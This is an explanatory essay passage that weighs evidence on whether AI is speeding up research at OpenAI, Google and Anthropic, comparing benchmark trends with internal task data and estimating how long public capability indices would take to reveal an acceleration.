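If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, it should also be doing so at other companies with similar models. OpenAI's account in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is broadly consistent with this. The company reports that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. It also says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

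OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to rise as quickly as these activity measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Like Anthropic's code count, the data show that AI is doing more of the work but don't measure how much better the resulting models are.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, which is stronger evidence of a real change than a bend in a capability index. However, renewed investment in pretraining could also explain the faster fall.

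Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate AI's ability to do real research. He uses models' benchmark scores to estimate the length of task they should complete 80% of the time, then compares this with the length implied by their success on the companies' internal tasks. The benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal result and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he extrapolates a task length of 26.7 hours from the benchmarks, while the internal data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

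Naam also finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is good evidence against treating an AECI point as a fixed amount of useful research. It is weaker evidence against METR's conclusion, because AI can speed up a laboratory by handling short, well-specified tasks while people do the rest. Internal task records may also include requests that no model or person could complete, which would sharply lower the 80% figure. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic may be ahead of the other two companies.

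He used little Anthropic data because the company has published less of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed regular public measurements of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The share of research that AI performs, tracked over several generations of models, would be the most direct public evidence of a feedback loop. If the compute figures separate experiments from large training runs, they could help settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli.

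### What this means for the record from 2020 to 2025

METR places the start of the faster period in October 2025, so data ending that December cover only about three months of it. Suppose an index had been rising 15 points a year, like the ECI, and its rate doubled that October. By the end of December it would be less than 4 points above its old trend, which is only slightly more than the 3 points by which a typical model differs from the trend. With a new model every two months, a test would have had about a 7% chance of detecting the change, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

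AI also played a smaller role in those three months than in the rest of the faster period. METR thinks other factors mattered a great deal then, and the code data suggest that AI was speeding up software progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Even a perfect measurement of capability through 2025 would therefore have shown little acceleration caused by AI.

People inside Anthropic could soon see the change, but it surprised most forecasters who studied the public record. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz. The flat trend through 2025 did not predict the following year well, as one would expect if AI's share of research was small but growing quickly.

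Public data should eventually show whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. On the same assumptions, a doubling of the pace of progress across the whole frontier would take about ten months to detect with 80% power. Epoch AI's data through August 2026 show no such change. METR's estimate with all developers included is a speed-up of 1.4 times, which would take about 19 months to detect, so the public index might not show it until May 2027.
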